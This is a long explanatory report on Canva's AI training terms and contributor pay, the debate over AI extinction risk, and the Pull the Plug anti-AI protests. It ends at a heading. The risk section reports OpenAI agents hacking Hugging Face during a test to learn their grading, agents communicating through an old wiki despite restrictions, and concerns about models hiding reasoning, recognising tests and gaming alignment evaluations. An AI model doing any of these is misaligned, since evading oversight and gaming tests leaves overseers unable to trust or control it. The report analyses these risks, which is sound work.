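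Cliff Obrecht, Canva's co-founder and chief operating officer, told Gordon in April that a company with so many users had to own its models. Canva claimed that its AI services were seven times faster and 30 times cheaper than comparable ones from the leading developers. According to *Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026), the company released its first publicly available image-generation model, Craft, in October 2026, having trained it on templates designed by people.

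### Whose work Canva may use for training

Canva stores its users' own designs, as well as the templates, photographs and illustrations that contributors supply for users to build with.

Canva normally asks users' permission before training AI on their designs. The Phoblographer, a photography site, quoted a clause in the terms of use that lets Canva and its suppliers train AI on users' content if those users opt in through their account settings. The clause rules out training on content from Canva's service for schools. Affinity also told customers in a 2024 email, *Privacy policy update*, that Canva's users were opted out by default.

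A separate setting covers "general usage", such as which buttons people press and which colours and fonts they combine. The Phoblographer found this setting already on in a new account. By default, then, Canva could learn from how people used its software but not from the content of their private designs.

Canva made small changes to its privacy policy on 25 August 2026, a few weeks before the protest. An annotated copy of the *Privacy Policy* (2026) shows that Canva replaced its privacy email address with a web form and deleted a general statement that people could ask to see, correct or delete their data. Canva kept the clause that lets people manage whether their data is used to train AI. Canva's *Manage your privacy preferences* adds that members of managed teams cannot turn on some settings.

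Canva's *Beta Services Terms*, which were online in February 2026, made one large exception to the opt-in rule, for people testing its AI assistant. Canva could train its models on whatever testers typed or uploaded and on whatever the assistant produced, and testers' usual AI consent settings did not apply. Testers had to promise that they held the rights to their uploads. If a tester uploaded an illustrator's drawing without asking, the illustrator would have had no say and probably would never have known. It is unclear whether the same terms applied to the research preview of Canva AI 2.0 in April.

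The rule for contributors is harder to establish. In 2023 Canva pledged to train only on the work of contributors who opted in, and in 2025 Duncan Clark, who runs its European business, also described the arrangement for template makers as opt-in. But Philstar (2023) reported both that contributors would have to consent and that Canva would let them opt out. An unofficial copy of Canva's *Updates to Our Contributor Agreement (Jan 2026)* (2026) mentions only opt-outs. A group it calls Creator Brands could now manage these in their privacy settings as well as through a form.

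The opt-out in the notice either lets contributors withdraw consent they gave earlier or means that Canva includes some contributors' work in training unless they object. The second would contradict the pledge, and it is unclear from the notice which is right. Canva also told contributors that if they left their work on the site, it would assume they accepted the new agreement.

Canva does not allow contributors to submit AI-generated work, although it sells AI generation tools. A library full of AI output would probably be less useful to customers and for training AI models.

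None of these terms cover what other companies did before Canva started using their models. The University of Edinburgh's OER Service, which advises staff on openly licensed teaching materials, noted in *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features* that Canva was making efforts to train on work it had permission to use, but also relied on its partners' open-source models. The service advised staff not to put Canva's AI output in such materials because the legal position was uncertain.

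Canva offers large business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover them if someone sues over the intellectual property in AI content they made on its platform. This may make cautious companies more willing to use generated pictures, but it does not help illustrators whose work helped train the model.

### How Canva pays contributors

Contributors receive royalties from a pool that grows with Canva's subscription revenue. Canva explains on a help page that template makers' earnings rise with how often people download, print or present designs based on their templates. Photographers and illustrators earn when customers export designs that contain their premium items. Canva keeps the size of the pool confidential, so contributors cannot check whether their share is fair.

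Contributors who agreed to AI training were to get an initial bonus, then monthly payments for as long as Canva used their work. Adams said in 2023 that the amounts depended partly on how much work someone had contributed and how often it had been used, but Canva gave no rates.

Some news reports described the whole $200 million as payment for training. Affinity's email called it "AI and content royalties", which suggests the total also includes ordinary royalties. Even if all of it were for training, it would come to about $67 million a year, less than 2% of the revenue Canva claimed for 2025.

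Royalties based on use may also leave designers unpaid when a customer asks the AI for a poster instead of choosing a template, even if the model learned from their work. Canva's next AI product, Cora, partly addresses this by suggesting human-made templates as people work. When a user picks one, Canva pays its designer from the 2023 fund, according to *Canva admits it 'jumped the gun' on AI* (Gordon, 8 December 2026). Designers whose templates users don't pick would still get nothing.

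Contributors have little bargaining power. Under its *Contributor Quality and Participation Standards*, Canva can limit their submissions, pause their accounts or remove them from the programme if they fall short in two consecutive reviews.

### Job cuts

In April 2025 Canva cut 10 to 12 technical writers, who produced documentation for its engineering teams. A few months earlier it had strongly encouraged staff to use generative AI in their daily work. Canva told City AM that engineers could now write and maintain the documentation themselves with AI. The cuts were small, but they are unusually clear evidence of AI replacing workers because Canva itself linked them to AI. No other AI-related cuts at Canva in 2025 are known.

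A much larger reorganisation came in early November 2026, after the protest. The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* reported that 1,271 people, 22% of the staff, would have to change roles, relocate or leave. That total does not show how many lost their jobs. The article called the job cuts the first in Canva's history, evidently not counting the technical writers. Obrecht later said the cause was organisational sprawl, not AI.

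### Canva's defence and the designers' answer

Canva argues that its software opens design to people who could never hire a designer, and its usage figures are good evidence for this. City AM reported that more than 80 million students and teachers used Canva in 2025. A teacher who makes a worksheet is not taking a commission away from an illustrator. *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Canva's users had made 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents by September 2026.

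The company also says that AI takes over tedious work and leaves people the interesting part. In *AI creative workflows in focus for Canva* (Stevens, 2026), Clark gives the example that Claude can rename hundreds of layers in an Affinity document. Creative Bloq's report on a September update that added more than 100 features was headlined *Massive Canva update aims to "automate the tedious, keep the craft"* (Coggan, 2026).

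Designers and agencies worry more about losing work from customers who can afford to hire them, and what Canva says about teachers doesn't address that worry. Over 95% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used Canva in 2025. The software company Salesforce said Canva had helped it cut the cost of each design by 66%. City AM did not report how much of the saving came from AI or from paying designers less, but designers' time is a large part of what a design costs.

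The argument about tedious work has a similar limit, because freelancers charge for tedious work too. Clark told City AM that there is "always a human layer" of fine-tuning and editing, but CREAATIF found that some freelancers already do that work on AI output for less money.

### Why Canva slowed its AI rollout

By August 2026 Canva had slowed the release of Canva AI 2.0 and cut its forecast for annual revenue growth from 30% to 20%. Chief executive Melanie Perkins explained to Osmonbekov (*AI was supposed to power Canva's next act*, 2026) that demand had "significantly exceeded" expectations and that each AI task cost too much for a broad release.

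An additional user of ordinary software costs the company almost nothing, but every AI request uses computing power that someone has to pay for, and nearly nine in ten of Canva's users pay nothing. People were making three times as many designs with the new version as with the old one. Perkins said Canva had reduced the cost of a task by nearly 90% since April. Dina (2026) reported in *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* that two of the company's early investors had nevertheless cut their valuation of it to $34.9 billion.

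In December Obrecht gave a less flattering explanation. *Australia’s Canva unveils ‘anti-slop’ AI model, eyes return to growth and IPO* (Kaye, 2026) reports that high charges for other companies' AI tools were part of the problem. But Obrecht also told Gordon that "the product quality just wasn't there", and that Canva would probably have accepted the cost if the product had been good enough to bring in growth. Both accounts can be true if many people tried the tools for free and few went on to pay. In these interviews neither Perkins nor Obrecht gave creative workers' objections as a reason for slowing down.

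Adams discussed the slowdown in *Why Canva hit the brakes on its huge AI rollout* (John, 2026), which Creative Bloq published on 17 September, probably two days after the London event. Adams advised other brands to look beyond the hype of the biggest AI models. Canva was doing much the same by replacing some of the expensive models it rented with cheaper ones of its own. This makes its terms for contributors more important, because a model trained on Canva's library uses the work of people who have a contract with the company and should be able to refuse.

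## The claim that AI could cause human extinction, 2023 to 2026

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction worry about future systems that could do research, write software and act on their own better than people can. Canva's software is not itself the danger they have in mind.

### The argument

Most versions of the argument rest on four premises:

1. AI may come to exceed people at most tasks, including the work of building better AI.
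2. Its goals may not match ours, because developers shape a model's behaviour through training and cannot simply write their intentions into it.
3. People may be unable to correct or stop it, especially if it can predict what they will try.
4. Competition pushes developers on regardless, since each expects a rival to continue if it stops.

If all four are true, people could lose control of something more capable than they are, but it takes a further argument to explain why that would kill them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), pointed out that human bodies are made of useful resources and that people need many more to survive. An AI pursuing some goal on a large enough scale might take the land, energy and materials that people depend on, even if it was not hostile to them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thought it more likely that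 such an AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way". Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route, in which people lose control of one part of society after another without any sudden takeover.

The premises show at most that extinction is possible. To estimate how likely it is, one can give each of the four premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply these probabilities. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance gets about 41% for all four, while someone who gives each a 40% chance gets less than 3%. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

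### Objections and replies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, dispute the premise that AI will surpass people in a way that matters. The two computer scientists reject treating AI like "a separate species" and compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming rivals to humanity. They offer "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation for policy. They think people would have time to adapt, because a new capability changes the world only as organisations adopt it, which usually takes decades and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

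Slow adoption is less reassuring if the danger arises inside an AI company before any customer has the product. In September 2026, the same two researchers accepted part of this criticism in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still think most of their framework has held up.

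One objection to the premise about goals is that today's models mostly do what people want. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025), agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", meaning that their behaviour fits human intentions. But Hubinger remains very worried about future models. People can check the work of a well-behaved model now, but the good behaviour may not continue in models whose work they cannot follow. Alignment is also hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

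Some critics doubt that an AI would ever want power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, gives this objection some support. Respondents estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. The usual reply is that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI might seek it even if it didn't value power itself. The survey also found that 54% of respondents, after reading a summary of the argument that advanced AI gives you what you ask for and not what you want, rated it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

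The idea that people may be unable to stop AI became much less abstract in 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known controls, such as limiting what agents can access, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They are also reassured that the warning came early, when the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks.

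Many AI safety researchers draw the opposite lesson and expect later agents to learn to hide their reasoning, so that people notice less. The incident doesn't show who is right. But if OpenAI could have prevented it with known methods and did not use them, it is better evidence that companies neglect precautions than that control is impossible. That would be bad news too, because control methods only help if companies use them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

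The remaining issue is competition. Developers can choose to slow down, and Cotra reports that after the 2026 incidents both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some training to improve safety. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause in principle.

Supporting a pause in principle is easier than pausing alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which all the companies might be safer if they all slowed down, but one that slows down alone falls behind and leaves the danger in place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei hopes to raise standards across the industry by example, and wrote that this is "hugely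 more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". In the same exchange, he defended changes to Anthropic's safety policy that, according to the critic, had removed its commitments to slow or stop on its own. If even a company that takes the danger seriously concludes it must keep up, the premise about competition looks fairly strong, though a binding agreement could change the incentives.

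### From a one-sentence statement to street protests

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, which presumably made it easier to sign. That November the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

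For some time the claim attracted more attention from officials than from protesters. In November 2025 Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote that campaigns centred on existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization". They suggested several psychological reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. The February march in London took place three months later.

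After the incidents with OpenAI's agents and similar ones at Anthropic, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. Huck reported that Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer, helped to organise an emergency protest in response.

On 14 September, probably the day before Canva's London event, Kapoor and Narayanan observed that warnings about existential risk were increasingly reaching the public. That makes it less surprising that Pull the Plug's activists raised extinction at a design company's event.

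Politicians also discussed the dangers of AI. On 30 September, Chris Painter testified at a U.S. Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Painter is the president of METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The hearing was about attacks by AI agents, a much narrower subject than extinction. In November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

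### Do most experts put the chance at 10 to 50 percent?

PauseAI's press release about the February march quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose AI textbook is widely used. Russell said that most experts think the chance of human extinction is between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human at almost everything.

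*Thousands of AI Authors* is the largest survey for checking this. It dates from 2023, before most of the progress that now worries people, so its results don't show what researchers think today. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Every participant received a general question about the long-run effects of AI, followed by one of three questions about extinction.

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
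|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run effect on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that AI able to outperform people at every task will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
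| The chance that future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, while a few very high answers can pull up the mean. If nine researchers say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Three of the four means fall within Russell's range, but the typical researcher's answer was at or below the bottom of that range.

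Russell's claim was about most experts, so the share who gave at least 10% is a better test. It ranged from 38% to 51.4%, depending on the question. Even the highest share must include some experts who gave more than 50%, which is outside his range. Most of the questions counted severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so estimates for extinction alone would probably have been lower.

Russell could object that his figure is conditional: it assumes that companies build superintelligence. The researchers' answers about "future AI advances" are unconditional and allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds it. If AI could cause extinction only through superintelligence, the two are related like this:

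chance of extinction = chance of superintelligence × chance of extinction if it exists

Suppose a researcher puts the overall chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of superintelligence at 50%. The chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence is then 5% divided by 50%, or 10%. If the researcher instead puts the chance of superintelligence at 25%, the result is 20%. So Russell could still be right even if a survey found a median of 5% for the overall chance of extinction.

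But the question in the first row of the table was conditional too, and its median answer was also 5%. Its condition was weaker than Russell's, since AI that outperforms people at every task might do so by only a small margin. Another group of respondents gave a median 60% chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans" within 30 years of reaching that point. Dividing 5% by 60% gives about 8%, which is rough because it combines answers from different people, but is still below 10%. The survey does not support Russell's claim about most experts.

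The survey doesn't supply a reliable alternative figure either. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined, yet the researchers asked about it gave higher estimates. Questions that assumed highly capable AI should also, if anything, have produced higher estimates, but the mean in the first row is the lowest in the table. The wording evidently affected the answers. The survey's report mentions an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. They gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other rare events.

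Critics have also complained about how the survey asked about extinction. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, says that everyone who completed the survey was asked about outcomes like extinction in two ways, and that all four versions of the question had a median of 5% or 10%. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that one odd question produced the result. It doesn't address the more basic problem, which the survey's report acknowledges, that AI researchers have no particular record of forecasting well.

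Russell's range better matches the estimates of well-known individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven people, seven of which lie between 10% and 50%. The lowest, below 0.01%, is from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the highest, 99.9%, is from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people count permanent disempowerment as "doom" and others count only extinction, so the eleven were not all estimating the same thing. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10–20% in this list but 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

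Famous people who speak out about AI risk may know more about it than the average researcher. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risks also tended to give higher estimates. It is hard to tell whether the study or the worry came first, because worried people have more reason to study the subject.

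Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a smaller survey, put a similar question, worded slightly differently, to people who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk at Harvard University. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the newest large expert panel, asked about catastrophe rather than extinction. It gathered the judgements of 272 experts through a Delphi study, in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is roughly one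 person in 8,000 worldwide, and a large enough cyberattack might cause the financial loss without killing anyone. The panel's answers are therefore evidence of serious concern about the next few years, but they cannot be used to update the 2023 estimates of extinction.

### What METR concluded about current models

Evidence about existing models is more concrete than a survey but covers a shorter period. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed, among other dangers, whether its models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It expected its safeguards to deal with much of the remaining risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document,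 pointed out that the overall rating had nevertheless risen from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

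A model that cannot carry out a long, complicated plan without making mistakes or attracting attention is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. METR could therefore judge the risk low without deciding whether the models were well aligned. To rely on safeguards instead, it would have needed good evidence that Anthropic's monitoring catches a model that is trying to avoid it. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, in which case good behaviour in a test would be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

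On the extinction argument, METR was reassured mainly because AI was not yet capable enough. It did not find that the models' goals certainly matched human goals, or that people could reliably stop the models if they didn't. This kind of reassurance weakens as AI improves. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by another METR team (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

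The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review covered one company's models at one time, and it assessed the risk of catastrophe, which can fall far short of extinction. It therefore gives little support to either Russell's range or the view that the long-term risk is negligible.

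### The possible link to Canva

Nobody has recorded how the activists connected Canva to extinction, but they could reasonably have argued that it helps fund the competition they fear. Canva pays Anthropic and OpenAI, which are building more powerful AI, to use their models. Its products also bring those models to a very large audience.

That makes Canva one of many business customers of the companies the argument is about. Without knowing how much it pays them, one cannot tell how much difference its business makes. If the premise about competition is right, losing one customer would not stop the race either, since developers would look for revenue elsewhere. A campaign against customers would need to persuade many of them, or use one well-known company to draw attention to the rest.

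The link was also weakening as Canva replaced some of the models it rented with its own. An activist concerned only about extinction should welcome that change, but an illustrator might not, because Canva's models can take her work as easily as another company's can.

Another possible complaint is that events such as AI Vision make AI seem harmless. A marketing manager who enjoys using design tools there may worry less about AI in general, including the kinds that might be dangerous. This is plausible, but it is a complaint about public attitudes, and no evidence shows what Canva's guests thought about extinction before or after the event.

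### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics of AI companies would rather nobody raised extinction at such a protest. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who share this view think talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions and lost work. Some add that it suits technology companies because it makes their products seem immensely powerful and directs attention to the future.

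*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. By that standard, even the 5% median from the 2023 survey is far too high to dismiss. But the critics could accept this argument for taking extinction seriously and still be right that the subject takes attention from other problems.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June.

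The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers took these from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same for each group. The fourth group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

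Reading about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it slightly increased their belief that AI could cause them. In the third experiment, every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely.

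One result from the second experiment favours the critics. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It did not appear in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance. But only the second experiment had British participants, so the third did not test the public that Pull the Plug is trying to persuade.

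The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. But they measured opinions immediately after a single reading, before the incidents of 2026. The critics also worry about how governments, journalists and campaigners use limited time and money. A minister could still care about illustrators' incomes but give the only available slot for legislation to a bill on advanced AI. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is a sensible aim but does not remove such choices.

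AI researchers seem able to worry about both extinction and other harms from AI. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. More than half also gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance.

Claims about extinction may be more likely to crowd out other concerns in a single protest than in public opinion as a whole. Activists who interrupt a conference have little time to explain themselves, and anyone reporting it may choose the more dramatic complaint. Trippenbach and colleagues found that public concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms such as lost jobs. If they are right, the activists were more likely to win over Canva's guests by talking about creative work than about extinction.

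The complaint about creative work also does not depend on the extinction argument. A review of *AI as Normal Technology* on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not extend to laws on the harms of existing AI, including the displacement of workers. Someone in the audience could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that extinction is a poor basis for policy and still think Canva should pay the people whose work trained its models.

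## Pull the Plug from late 2025 to summer 2026

Before the Canva protest, Pull the Plug had campaigned mostly about present harms such as lost income, surveillance and misinformation. It wanted ordinary people to decide what Britain should do about AI, but did not say what most of those decisions should be.

### Founders, staff and money

Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, founded the group with Frieda Lurken, whom Transformer describes as a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Her contributor profile on Ecohustler, an environmental website, says she helped set up Extinction Rebellion in 2018 and later campaigned with Defend Our Juries and Heat Strike.

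Extinction Rebellion became known for blocking roads and bridges in London, and for demanding that the government follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly on the climate. Pull the Plug makes almost the same demand about AI, probably in part because of Lurken's experience. The group describes its founders only as "a small group of ordinary people". That is fair in that they were not AI specialists, but it leaves out that one of them had been involved in organised protest for years.

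By December 2026 the group listed a team of five by first name: a content lead, a campaigner, a fundraiser who also campaigns, a technician, and Harry, presumably Atkinson, who works on the YouTube channel and helps with "outreach and actions". Lurken is not on the list. The technician, Lewis, says he built the group's website "without using AI at all".

The fundraiser collects money from members, foundations and individual donors. The group does not name the foundations or give amounts on its team page. For comparison, PauseAI's British branch put its costs at about £100,000 a year in *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of its work up to spring 2026.

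### Earlier campaigning

Pull the Plug's team speaks to journalists, writes opinion pieces, runs a campaign at universities and supports local opposition to data centres. Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty data centres* lists the group as a supporter of two days of protests across Britain in late February 2026. The Star's *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026) predicted that the group's London march would be among the biggest of these protests.

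The march is Pull the Plug's only large action on record before September, and the group is not known to have interrupted a company's event before Canva's. It does recruit people for more than marching, though. Its sign-up form for the December march lists "Action Planning" and "Action Taking" as volunteer options separate from outreach and making art.

### Which harms the group stresses

The closest match to the complaint about creative workers is in an unofficial copy of what appears to be Pull the Plug's home page from early 2026. The group objected there that AI produces videos, images and text for almost nothing by copying the work of people "who weren't asked permission and who didn't get paid". Unlike the call to the December march, this objection covers the kind of AI that Canva sells. The group also warned that employers were replacing staff with AI, that teenagers were using chatbots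 for mental health support and that AI discriminates against women and minorities.

It came closer to the extinction complaint in one sentence, which mentioned experts who fear what would happen if AI "goes rogue" after becoming part of essential infrastructure. That sentence warns about a serious future danger but not clearly about extinction, since an AI that disrupted hospitals or the power supply could do enormous damage without killing everyone.

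A later article on the group's website makes the complaint at Canva's event more surprising. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on 8 October, Jones (2026) dismissed AI researchers' recent warnings of extinction as "criti-hype", or exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. Ioan Marc Jones, apparently the Ioan listed as the group's content lead, argued that such warnings lead the public to suspect companies of hiding everyday harms such as copyright theft. But Jones also called the existential threat "very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", and gave the examples of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure.

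Jones claimed there was no evidence for one route to extinction, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. That was too strong, given METR's view the following month that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

If the activists at Canva's event warned of literal extinction, they went further than anything their group is known to have published. They may have been speaking for themselves, or the group's members may disagree about this.

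The group says it is not "anti-AI". On its early home page it accepted that AI was useful for checking spelling and for DIY tips, and said it was only "pulling the plug on a handful of AI billionaires". Nearly everything else it publishes about AI is critical. But its demand that the government carry out whatever a citizens' assembly decides supports its claim, because an assembly might well approve uses of AI that the group dislikes.

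### The march of 28 February 2026

The march began at noon on a Saturday outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road, near King's Cross station. PauseAI had promised a legal, non-violent and "family-friendly" event that the organisers had discussed with the police, but the march still held up traffic. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile but detailed account in The Spectator, Evans (2026) describes the marchers deliberately walking into a bus lane, stopping three lanes of vehicles near Euston Road and trapping an ambulance for a few minutes. They then turned into York Way and heard speeches outside the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google.

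Several speeches were about technology companies in general. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, she also called for regulators with the resources to audit algorithms and penalise companies that cause harm.

Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, spoke about electricity. Companies had asked to connect about 140 planned data centres to the British grid. Together these could need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand of 45 gigawatts on the coldest day that February. Companies may not build every data centre they request a connection for, so the 50-gigawatt figure probably overstates future demand.

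The speakers from PauseAI focused on more powerful systems. Maxime Fournes, who runs the international organisation and had worked in the AI industry for twelve years, told the people in the crowd that they had different concerns but had all concluded that AI should slow down. His colleague Irina Tavera warned about autonomous weapons and argued that countries could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear weapons.

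The marchers were as varied as the speakers. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came together, one carrying a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything" and had taken her six hours to make. She told Transformer that AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". A musician suggested licensing particular uses of AI instead of banning it. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that existing models could cause a catastrophe but "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity". Evans heard marchers enthusiastically repeat a chant that everyone would die if companies built "Big AI".

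So activists on a London street had combined the two complaints seven months before they were made at Canva's event. This is the best evidence that the combination came naturally to people in Pull the Plug's circle, even though the group's own publications devote little space to extinction.

The march ended at St George the Martyr, a church in Bloomsbury, with free hot food and an assembly. Assemble, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, organised the discussion. Participants talked in small groups about their fears and what to do about them. Real Media reported that dozens of people worked out a strategy for building the movement, which Pull the Plug would promote in the following months. The participants had chosen to join a protest about AI rather than being selected by lot, so their conclusions could not represent the British public.

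### How many people marched

In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the group describes marching with "thousands of other people". No other account reports a crowd nearly that large.

| Account | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | The rally before the march |
| Real Media | Around 200 | People who went to the companies' offices |
| Transformer | About 300 | The estimated peak |
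| PauseAI | More than 300 | People who marched |
| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | "Thousands" | People who marched |

The best-supported figure is about 300 people at the peak. Transformer's reporter attended, and PauseAI gave nearly the same figure despite having reason to prefer a larger one. sayyesdono, who took part, also mentions "a few hundred people" in a critical blog post, *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. The lower figures from Evans and Real Media are compatible with a crowd that grew after the opening rally.

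Pull the Plug's total of 500 could be right if many people came and went during the afternoon. Only dozens took part in the assembly, so most of the extra 200 would have had to join the march but be absent at its peak. There is no independent count of them.

The February march of three hundred people was small by London standards, but PauseAI's previous protest, in the summer of 2025, had attracted only a few dozen. *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that attendance at PauseAI's protests had been doubling about every seven months. According to the same review, PauseAI and Pull the Plug were represented in equal numbers on the February march. If so, roughly half of the marchers came from a group that had not existed the previous summer, and attributing the whole increase to PauseAI's growth would be misleading.

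### PauseAI and its demand

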